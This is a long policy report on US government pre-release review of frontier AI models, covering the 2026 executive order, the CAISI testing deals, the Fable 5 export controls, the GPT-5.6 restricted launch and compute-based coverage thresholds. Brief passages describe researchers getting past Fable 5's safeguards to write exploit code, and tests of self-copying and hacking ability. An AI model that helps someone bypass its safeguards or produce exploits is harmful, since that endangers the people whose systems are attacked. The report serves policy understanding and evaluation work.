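# Government review of frontier AI models before release: which models are covered and who may test them

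## What it means to review a model before release

Pre-release review of AI models, or gating, is any arrangement in which a government or government-backed body examines a model before release and can influence whether, when or to whom the developer releases it. Regulators have long done something similar for medicines and airliners, but the practice is only a few years old for AI. US officials signed their first voluntary agreements to test unreleased models in 2024. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers of the most capable models to let the government examine them before release.

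Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic build them to write, program and reason about almost any subject, and dangerous skills develop along with the useful ones. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview, attributes the model's skill at breaking into software to its general strength in coding and reasoning. Developers will therefore have trouble making a model excellent at programming without also making it excellent at hacking.

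The words "at the time" mean that a model stops counting as frontier once better models appear, even though its abilities haven't changed. A rule that covers frontier models therefore applies to different models each year, while a rule based on a fixed level of danger covers a growing number of them.

### From training to release

Developers train a model by using computers to adjust billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well on huge amounts of text and other data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The finished weights are a file, and anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model.

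Developers release a model in stages, starting with use inside the company. Anthropic's own staff spent several weeks using Mythos Preview to look for software flaws before the company announced it. A developer may then give trusted partners access before the general public. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

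General access means that anyone, or anyone who pays, can use the model through a website or a programming interface. The weights stay on machines that the developer controls, so the developer can still watch for abuse, block certain requests or switch the model off. A developer that publishes the weights loses these controls, because people can then download the open-weight model, run it on their own hardware and alter it, and nobody can recall the copies. In his executive order of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023), President Biden stated that publishing weights can bring substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks, such as the removal of a model's safeguards.

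Few models go through every stage. Some never leave the company, and many developers never publish weights. A review has to happen at some stage, and the choice of stage changes what it can achieve. If officials had examined Mythos Preview only just before a public launch, more than fifty outside organisations would already have been using it.

### What a government can do before a release

The lightest role for a government is to receive notice. Under President Biden's 2023 order, companies training the largest models had to tell the Commerce Department their plans, who held the model weights, and how they protected them. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Officials did not examine the models themselves, so notice alone falls short of review.

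A government with access to the model can run its own tests. Most of these are dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful. For example, a tester might give the model a program and see whether it can find an unknown flaw and write code that exploits it. The 2023 order named several other subjects for such tests, including help with biological weapons and a model's potential to copy itself to other machines.

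Testers often want the model without its usual safeguards, because a model that refuses to write attack code may still be able to write it, and a user who gets past the refusal will have the model's full ability. In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) noted that developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions measures what the model can do, but checking whether the safeguards would hold requires a separate test.

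Access alone gives officials no power over a model's release. They can tell the developer what they found, but they cannot make it act. They can also help pick the trusted partners, which gives them some influence over who gets the model early.

The strictest form of review is approval, where a developer may not release a model until an official has agreed. President Trump's June 2026 order expressly disclaims any such licensing requirement. But ten days after he signed it, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models. Mayer Brown called this use of export controls unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

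### Which models, which testers, what consequences

Anyone who designs a review has to decide which models it covers, who tests them, and what follows from the results. People can agree on one of these questions and disagree on the others, and much of the argument about gating is confused because people treat them as one question.

The coverage threshold is the rule that separates covered models from the rest. President Biden's order set it by training compute, at more than 10²⁶ operations for most models and more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. These thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department defined better ones. The order also required companies to report any large computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven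 and a half days. Real training runs reach only part of the theoretical speed; at a third of it, the same computation would take about five weeks.

President Trump's 2026 order uses capability instead. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of classified tests of hacking skill. The NSA is the US intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps to defend sensitive government networks. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, pointed out that the order gives this role to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

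Developers test their own models, and those were the only results the 2023 order required them to report. The main civilian tester in the US government is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST within the Commerce Department. CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is now the industry's primary government contact for testing commercial AI systems. The British government's counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also tests frontier models. Private organisations do similar work, usually by arrangement with the developer.

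A worrying result may have no consequences, or the developer may, by choice or under orders, strengthen the safeguards, postpone the launch, release the model to fewer people or keep it in-house. The reporting duty of 2023 required companies to describe the measures they had taken, but it gave officials no power to hold a model back.

The consequences of a review affect how carefully the government must define which models are covered and choose who tests them. If a covered company only has to fill in a form, a crude threshold does little harm, since a company wrongly covered loses a few days of staff time. If coverage can delay a release by several months, the company may lose its lead over a competitor, and it will want to know exactly where the threshold is and how to contest it. Testing errors also matter much more when the results can block a release than when they are only advice, because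 a bad test could keep a product off the market without good reason or let a dangerous one through.

Which models a review covers can also depend on who tests them. A company can count the operations used in training without anyone's help, and can usually estimate the total before training starts. But nobody can apply a capability threshold until someone has tested the model, so under a capability rule, whoever runs the tests has a large say in which models are covered, even if someone else formally makes that decision.

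### How the US review came about

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Its reporting requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, in The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which rescinded dozens of Biden's orders.

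Voluntary testing continued after the repeal. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum on August 29, 2024, that gave the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart on suggesting safety improvements to the companies. The Trump administration kept the arrangement but renegotiated its terms to suit its own priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and left out some frontier companies.

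Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. According to Anthropic, the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had found nearly all of them without human steering. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The company said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave the model to its partners so they could repair their own systems, and said it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive uses with US officials. Anthropic staged this release on its own initiative, two months before the government had a formal process for staged release.

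CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, which brought the number of developers to five. NIST reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models the public had never seen.

The White House was meanwhile preparing an executive order. It had invited leading AI executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly called it off. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, wrote that Mythos had partly inspired that draft, and considered the eventual order a fundamental shift away from the administration's hands-off approach. Accounts differ on how much the text changed between the shelved draft and the final order. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, described the two as nearly identical. Washington Technology, in *Trump signs AI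 executive order after postponement last month* (2026), reported that the final text scaled back federal oversight and that earlier drafts had set 90 days of early access. The 90-day period may have come from a version older than the late-May draft.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, with a voluntary access period of up to 30 days. The main events since then are these:

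- June 12: The Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models; by July 1 the company had restored global access to Fable 5, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.
- August 3: A White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the voluntary framework under the June order but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.
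- September 29: Six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.
- December 3: The same six (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to form safety teams and hire external auditors by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

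## How the current US review works, and how voluntary it is

The US review rests on section 3 of Executive Order 14409. President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026, giving three officials 60 days to set up the review: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War acting through the director of the NSA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks. They had to consult the Commerce Department, where CAISI does its testing, but did not have to share control with it.

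Formally, any developer can decline to take part. But within four weeks of the signing, the government had forced one company to withdraw two models and persuaded another to restrict a launch.

### The steps in section 3

The officials' first task is to build a benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing models by score. The benchmark measures only hacking skill, so the review would not cover a model just because it could help someone make a biological weapon. President Biden's 2023 order, by contrast, had named biological weapons as a subject for testing.

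The director of the NSA then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Both the benchmark and the threshold are secret, which has led to a dispute over how a company could contest a decision. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its model scored.

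The order also calls for a voluntary framework that lets developers ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give officials access to it for up to 30 days, on agreed terms for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property.

Under the text in the Federal Register, the 30-day period ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which is earlier than the public release date that press accounts usually give. If a developer planned to give its partners a model on October 1, officials could start testing it on September 1. The order doesn't limit how long partners may have the model before the public does, so the public launch could come months after government testing begins and still comply with the order.

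Developers and officials choose the trusted partners together. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and another part of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible recipients of covered models. Early access also has commercial value, since a company that has the model first can repair its software before attackers get the same tool. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) warned that a say in choosing partners, combined with a classified benchmark, would give officials "a lever to pick winners and losers", though they thought the threat justified that risk.

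Section 3 does not set a standard that models must meet before release, or any consequence for a bad result, so officials who find something alarming during the 30 days can only advise.

### What the no-licensing clause does

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it "shall be construed to authorize the creation of" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said that the order "expressly forbids" a new regime of that kind, the conservative site NewsBusters reported in *Sacks Sets Record Straight*.

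The order's no-licensing clause only stops officials from citing section 3 as authority for a licensing scheme. They can still use powers they hold under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. The Commerce Department used one such power, over exports, ten days after the order. Section 5 also denies everyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer that thought an agency had broken the no-licensing promise couldn't sue on that ground.

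The president may also have given up less through the clause than it seems. A commentary in Just Security argued that he could not lawfully have created a permit process through this order, because the order cites no statute that would support one. On that view, a binding scheme would need a suitable existing law or a new one from Congress.

### The draft that the president would not sign

President Trump had been due to sign a version of the order in late May. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, the White House canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. Sacks had called the president that morning and reportedly passed on an industry worry that a voluntary review could become de facto licensing, slow American companies and help China catch up. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger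 the American lead.

The leaked draft, which Gizmodo published in *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, settles the disagreement over how much the order changed. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, while the signed order allows 30. The rest of Section 3 is almost word for word the same, including the NSA director's role, the selection of partners and the disclaimer.

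The shorter review period would reduce the number of models officials have to examine at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, officials would have about six models under review at any one time if each review took the full 90 days, and about two if each took 30. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI had the staff to review six at once.

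But the cut from 90 days to 30 did not address Sacks's objection that a voluntary review could become compulsory. If that can happen at 90 days, it can happen as easily at 30, and the draft already included the disclaimer meant to prevent it.

### The unpublished August framework

The officials had until August 1 to finish the benchmark and the framework. On August 3 a White House official said the framework had been ready on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official would not describe the framework's contents and said the government doesn't "broadcast" everything that is unclassified. The order requires secrecy for the benchmark but not for the framework, so the White House chose to withhold the framework.

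The next day, the Office of the National Cyber Director went through the document with representatives of more than ten companies, Gao (2026) reported in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present. Her sources mentioned a current draft and a possible further event, which is hard to reconcile with the official's statement that the work was complete.

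What the public knows of the contents comes from unnamed people who attended these briefings or heard about them. Their account, in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, runs as follows:

- The framework covers a model if it is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. It does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk".
- It excludes open models and expressly leaves developers free to distribute them after release.
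- During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments. Employees have limited access, and detailed logs record who uses the models.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, with no single office in charge.
- At the meeting, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release.

If this account is right, the framework defines covered models differently from the order. The order bases coverage only on hacking ability, while a national security risk could also come from a model's ability in chemistry. Either the NSA's hacking score alone decides coverage and the framework's broader wording adds nothing, or officials can cover a model for reasons their benchmark doesn't measure. A developer planning a launch would want to know which. The framework also excludes open models, which the order does not, and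 that exclusion raises separate problems.

The preference for nearly finished models makes sense partly because developers keep changing a model and its safeguards until late in the process, so a test of an early version may reveal little about the product customers get. But a developer who learns of a serious problem a few weeks before launch has little time to fix it and strong commercial reasons to release the model anyway.

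Gao names three officials who jointly lead the review: National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A developer that satisfies one of them can't be sure it has satisfied the other two.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations quickly called the secrecy "baffling" in a post that Forlini quoted. Gao reported that five Democratic senators had written to the White House just before the meeting to ask what standards it used to evaluate models, and that they wanted Congress to pass public rules. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. This matters particularly for the British government, because UK AISI had tested Anthropic's Fable 5 before its release in June, and American rules on who may see an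 unreleased model could end such testing.

The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on October 13, according to Conner's (2026) *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. No public version seems to have appeared since. The order doesn't require anyone to announce that a model has been designated "covered", so outsiders can't reliably find out which later models were reviewed.

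### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The two episodes that have shaped opinion about the review both took place in June, before the framework existed. The first began on June 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for everyone. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted organisations for defensive security work. These included about 150 additional organisations in 15 countries (Forrest, 2026, *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*).

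The US government, UK AISI and several private groups spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful tasks.

At 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals anywhere from using either model, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

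The department used an "is informed" letter, in which its Bureau of Industry and Security privately notifies a company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letters usually concern particular buyers, but this one applied to every foreign national, including those living in the United States.

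The legal basis for the restriction is doubtful, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users in a defined group of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to people from everywhere. It also relied on the concept of a "deemed export", under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Using Fable 5 may not count as a release, because users get answers to their questions but never see the model's weights or code. The department has itself treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it explained that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release.

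Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. This is a real concern, and Anthropic has complained about foreign laboratories doing it. But the export rules treat ordinary software more leniently. Showing a foreigner a finished program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to something like its source code. Anthropic complied with the directive while publicly disagreeing with it. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on June 23, partly on constitutional grounds that concern the limits of any government power to hold back a model.

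The reason for the directive is in dispute. The letter to Anthropic contained no details, and at first the company had only spoken evidence. It later learned that the government had acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the exploit, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is correct, the bypass gave attackers nothing they did not already have. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, though it named the models it used.

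The administration gave a different account. A US official said that Anthropic had refused to fix vulnerabilities in the models, and Sacks wrote that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had rejected requests to fix them or take the model down. Digital Today, a Korean outlet, reported both statements and also reported that the White House had no plan to extend the controls to other companies. Anthropic called the matter a misunderstanding.

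Commerce let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and withdrew the licence requirement for both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day, after being unavailable to everyone for 19 days. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. It also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. This is only Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion, but if it is accurate, it is harder to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide withdrawal.

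The company also made promises. In a letter that Reuters saw, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, as DW reported. Anthropic itself announced four commitments:

- to give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards;
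- to report serious jailbreaks quickly;
- to supply staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a common standard for the industry.

Some of this continued the testing that Anthropic had been doing with the government for almost two years. Still, the executive order lets developers choose whether to offer early access, and Anthropic promised more of it on the day the government lifted the export controls.

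### The restricted launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had a model of similar ability ready that same month. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked the company to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. An unnamed source said the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure of the safeguards. Lutnick had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the day before. The source said Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

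OpenAI agreed, and the next day it opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each of them and that OpenAI had not expected anything so strict. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. The difference matters because a company loses the final decision about its customers if it needs approval for each one, but not if it only shares their names. OpenAI also described the arrangement as voluntary, which Fortune (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's position.

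In OpenAI's own tests, the strongest version, Sol, fell below the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. In trials on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests can't anticipate every way of using a model and said this uncertainty was one reason for a phased release. But it objected to the government's role and did not want this kind of access process to become the long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks.

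CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI announced the launch date late that night. A White House official objected to the phrase, telling Axios for *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases. OpenAI made the model generally available on July 9, 13 days after the limited launch.

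OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month before June 26, so the process took around six weeks from the first previews to the public launch. The order doesn't rule that out, given when its 30-day period ends, but most people would expect a 30-day process to be shorter.

Google's next release attracted less attention. According to Forlini, the company said on July 21 that it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it. There were no reports of a dispute or a restricted launch, and the release was probably closer to what the order's drafters intended.

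### Does this amount to licensing?

Adam Conner, who directs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, has argued at greatest length that the review amounts to licensing. In the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime. But he argues that, taken together, the steps let the administration set the standard a model must meet, influence who gets it early, and have a say in when the public can have it, much as a licensing authority does. He thinks companies go along because they have seen the government take Anthropic's best models off the market, and so are less likely to see even a polite request as optional.

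People with quite different politics have concluded that the review is not voluntary in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the vetting "not voluntary at all" in the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as creating an involuntary preapproval regime in practice and treated the Fable and GPT-5.6 episodes as confirmation. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gao that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model is a national security risk.

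The administration says the law requires nothing. Sacks and the unnamed White House official both relied on the no-licensing clause, and the White House science office said the government was not overseeing all new models. This is an accurate description of the executive order, since a developer that never contacts the government breaks no rule in it.

It is much less convincing as a description of events in June, partly because of the administration's own account of the Fable case. If Anthropic is right that there was a misunderstanding, then Commerce acted hastily on thin evidence, and the episode is little evidence of what happens to companies that refuse to cooperate. But if Sacks is right, officials asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw a model, Anthropic refused, and a binding order followed, which is very close to the mechanism Conner describes. The administration can defend the order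 as a justified response to a stubborn company, but then it will find it hard to maintain that release decisions rest entirely with the companies.

The evidence on OpenAI is more mixed. Conner writes that the company certainly took note of what had happened to Anthropic. But according to Axios' source, OpenAI was already working with the administration on the launch before Anthropic withdrew its models. OpenAI may have cooperated willingly at first, then accepted the stricter terms because it no longer felt free to object. Or it may have judged that good relations with the government were worth two weeks of limited access. Its public statements are compatible with both explanations, and nobody outside the company can tell which is right.

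Another defence is that June was a transitional period. The framework was unfinished, officials had to improvise, and OpenAI itself presented the restricted launch as a short-term step towards a repeatable process. A finished framework could have addressed much of the criticism by setting out what the government may ask for and when a review ends. But the White House has kept it private, so the June episodes remain the best public evidence of how the government behaves when it is concerned about a model.

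The current arrangement, whether or not it counts as licensing, lacks protections that a licensing law could provide, such as published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. Anthropic instead received a letter on a Friday afternoon. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing regime, because officials acted after the release and without any agreed threshold for danger.

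Conner worries most about favouritism. He imagines a president who names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but leaves out its Democratic counterpart, or who delays one company's model while letting through a model from a competitor he has invested in. There is no evidence that either has happened. Suspicion about the Fable case arose mainly because Anthropic was already in conflict with the government. In February the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for "any lawful purpose". The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks after the Fable case weaken the theory that officials were targeting only Anthropic, though OpenAI received a request rather than the order Anthropic had been given.

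These critics can object to the current framework and still accept a role for government. Conner allows that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic has also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Thierer worries about politically unfavoured companies having to pull their models at short notice to satisfy particular officials. A secret framework leaves that possible, though a statute with clear limits might prevent it.

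## Ways to define a covered model: compute, capability and company size

The White House's unpublished framework reportedly does not clearly define "state of the art." Lawmakers elsewhere have written more exact rules, based on the computation that went into a model, what the finished model can do, or how much money the developer earns or spends. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared US state bills with rules abroad in *Toward a Federal Framework* and noted that disagreements over definitions and scope have historically been significant obstacles to legislation.

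### Counting the operations used in training

A developer can estimate a model's training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that make up the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. It takes about two (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models N is the number used per token.

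Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, so this model falls 4% short. Training it on 46 trillion tokens would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the law would cover it. The model would cross the threshold at about 41.7 trillion tokens, though its abilities need not change at that point.

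The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which the same model would pass after about 4.2 trillion tokens, a tenth of the way through its training. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. The model's developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but may try to show that the presumption is wrong.

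*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. Any company with a model at or above that level would have to join the proposed self-regulatory body. Thomas wrote in July that only a handful of models on the market met the threshold. He concedes that FLOP measure the scale of training rather than capability, and he wants a capability test to replace the threshold eventually.

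The developer chooses the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) before training starts, so officials can learn months in advance that a covered model is coming. They can also compare the developer's compute figure with the number of chips it used and how long it ran them.

The formula is less helpful for deciding which operations to count, because it describes only pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks successfully. California's SB 53 includes this later work in the total. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that industry observers at the time put everything after pretraining at 10 to 20% of a model's training compute and expected the share to rise. At 10%, the total for the 40-trillion-token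 model would be 9.6 × 10²⁵ ÷ 0.9, or about 1.07 × 10²⁶, so SB 53 would cover the model only because it counts training after pretraining.

Ball and Ramakrishnan list several harder cases. Developers increasingly train on text that another model wrote, and a rule could either count or ignore the computation used to write it. Producing text takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so if a 400-billion-parameter model wrote 10 trillion tokens, that would add 8 × 10²⁴ operations and raise the example's total from 9.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.04 × 10²⁶. Training runs also fail and restart from an earlier point, and it isn't obvious whether the lost work counts. A future model might keep learning after its release, so its total would keep growing.

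Lawmakers could settle each of these questions, but states might settle them differently and so cover different models. A company near the threshold would also have a reason to choose a counting method that kept it below. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that regulators would respond by auditing training records, which would be expensive and bring no matching gain in safety.

### Why training compute is a weak guide to danger

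Nobody has shown that models become dangerous at 10²⁶ operations. SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the same figure, and most of its supporters defended it as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. Laws often use rough proxies, and this one works as long as more training compute reliably gives models more dangerous abilities. Several developments have weakened that connection.

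Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's answers, is the simplest way to keep a capable model below a compute threshold. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, many of them from a larger model's answers, takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about 2.7% of California's threshold. The small model may acquire much of the larger one's skill, but a rule that counts only the small model's training leaves out the computation that produced the larger model. New York legislators tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act they first passed, in June 2025, which also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation for the new model cost more than $5 million.

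Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable with relatively little computation, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained this way to reason before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects within months. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of model capabilities rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the shift to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, though that doesn't prove they caused it.

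The compute used to run a model matters too. Models like o1 do better on many tasks when they generate more reasoning before answering. The 400-billion-parameter model in the example would use about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations to write a 1,000-token answer, and a thousand times as many to generate a million tokens of reasoning. An attacker could pay for the longer run, or run hundreds of copies in parallel, and get better results without any increase in the model's training compute.

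Better software is also reducing the computation needed to pretrain a model of a given capability, as Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* explains. If the amount needed halved every year, a model equal to one that takes 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁵ after about three years and four months. A fixed compute threshold would therefore exempt increasingly capable models.

The best recent evidence on this comes from Anthropic, which disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company as saying that many used "considerably less" and adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

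Critics of compute thresholds have often feared that they would cover too many models. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10²⁶ operations, and a rule written for a few frontier models could come to cover many ordinary ones. SB 1047 included a second condition to prevent this: training must have cost at least $100 million. Covering too many models may still become a problem, but for at least one leading developer, the compute threshold already misses models at the frontier.

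### Testing for dangerous capability

A capability threshold, such as the NSA's classified one for hacking skill under the June 2026 order, measures danger more directly than a compute threshold does. It can cover a small distilled model that is good at breaking into networks and leave out a very large one that isn't. It also doesn't need revising each time someone finds a cheaper way to train models.

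In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed that an industry-funded standards organisation under federal supervision should instead set the benchmarks that qualify a model for review. The organisation could include tests in subjects such as biology, which the order's benchmark leaves out. It could also publish some of the tests so that developers could work out whether a model was likely to qualify, though developers could easily train their models on published questions.

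Both versions are circular, since someone has to test a model to find out whether it must be tested. The order relies on developers to ask, which works only for those who want to cooperate. A compulsory scheme would have to either test every new model, which would be very expensive, or use a cheaper indicator to decide which ones to test.

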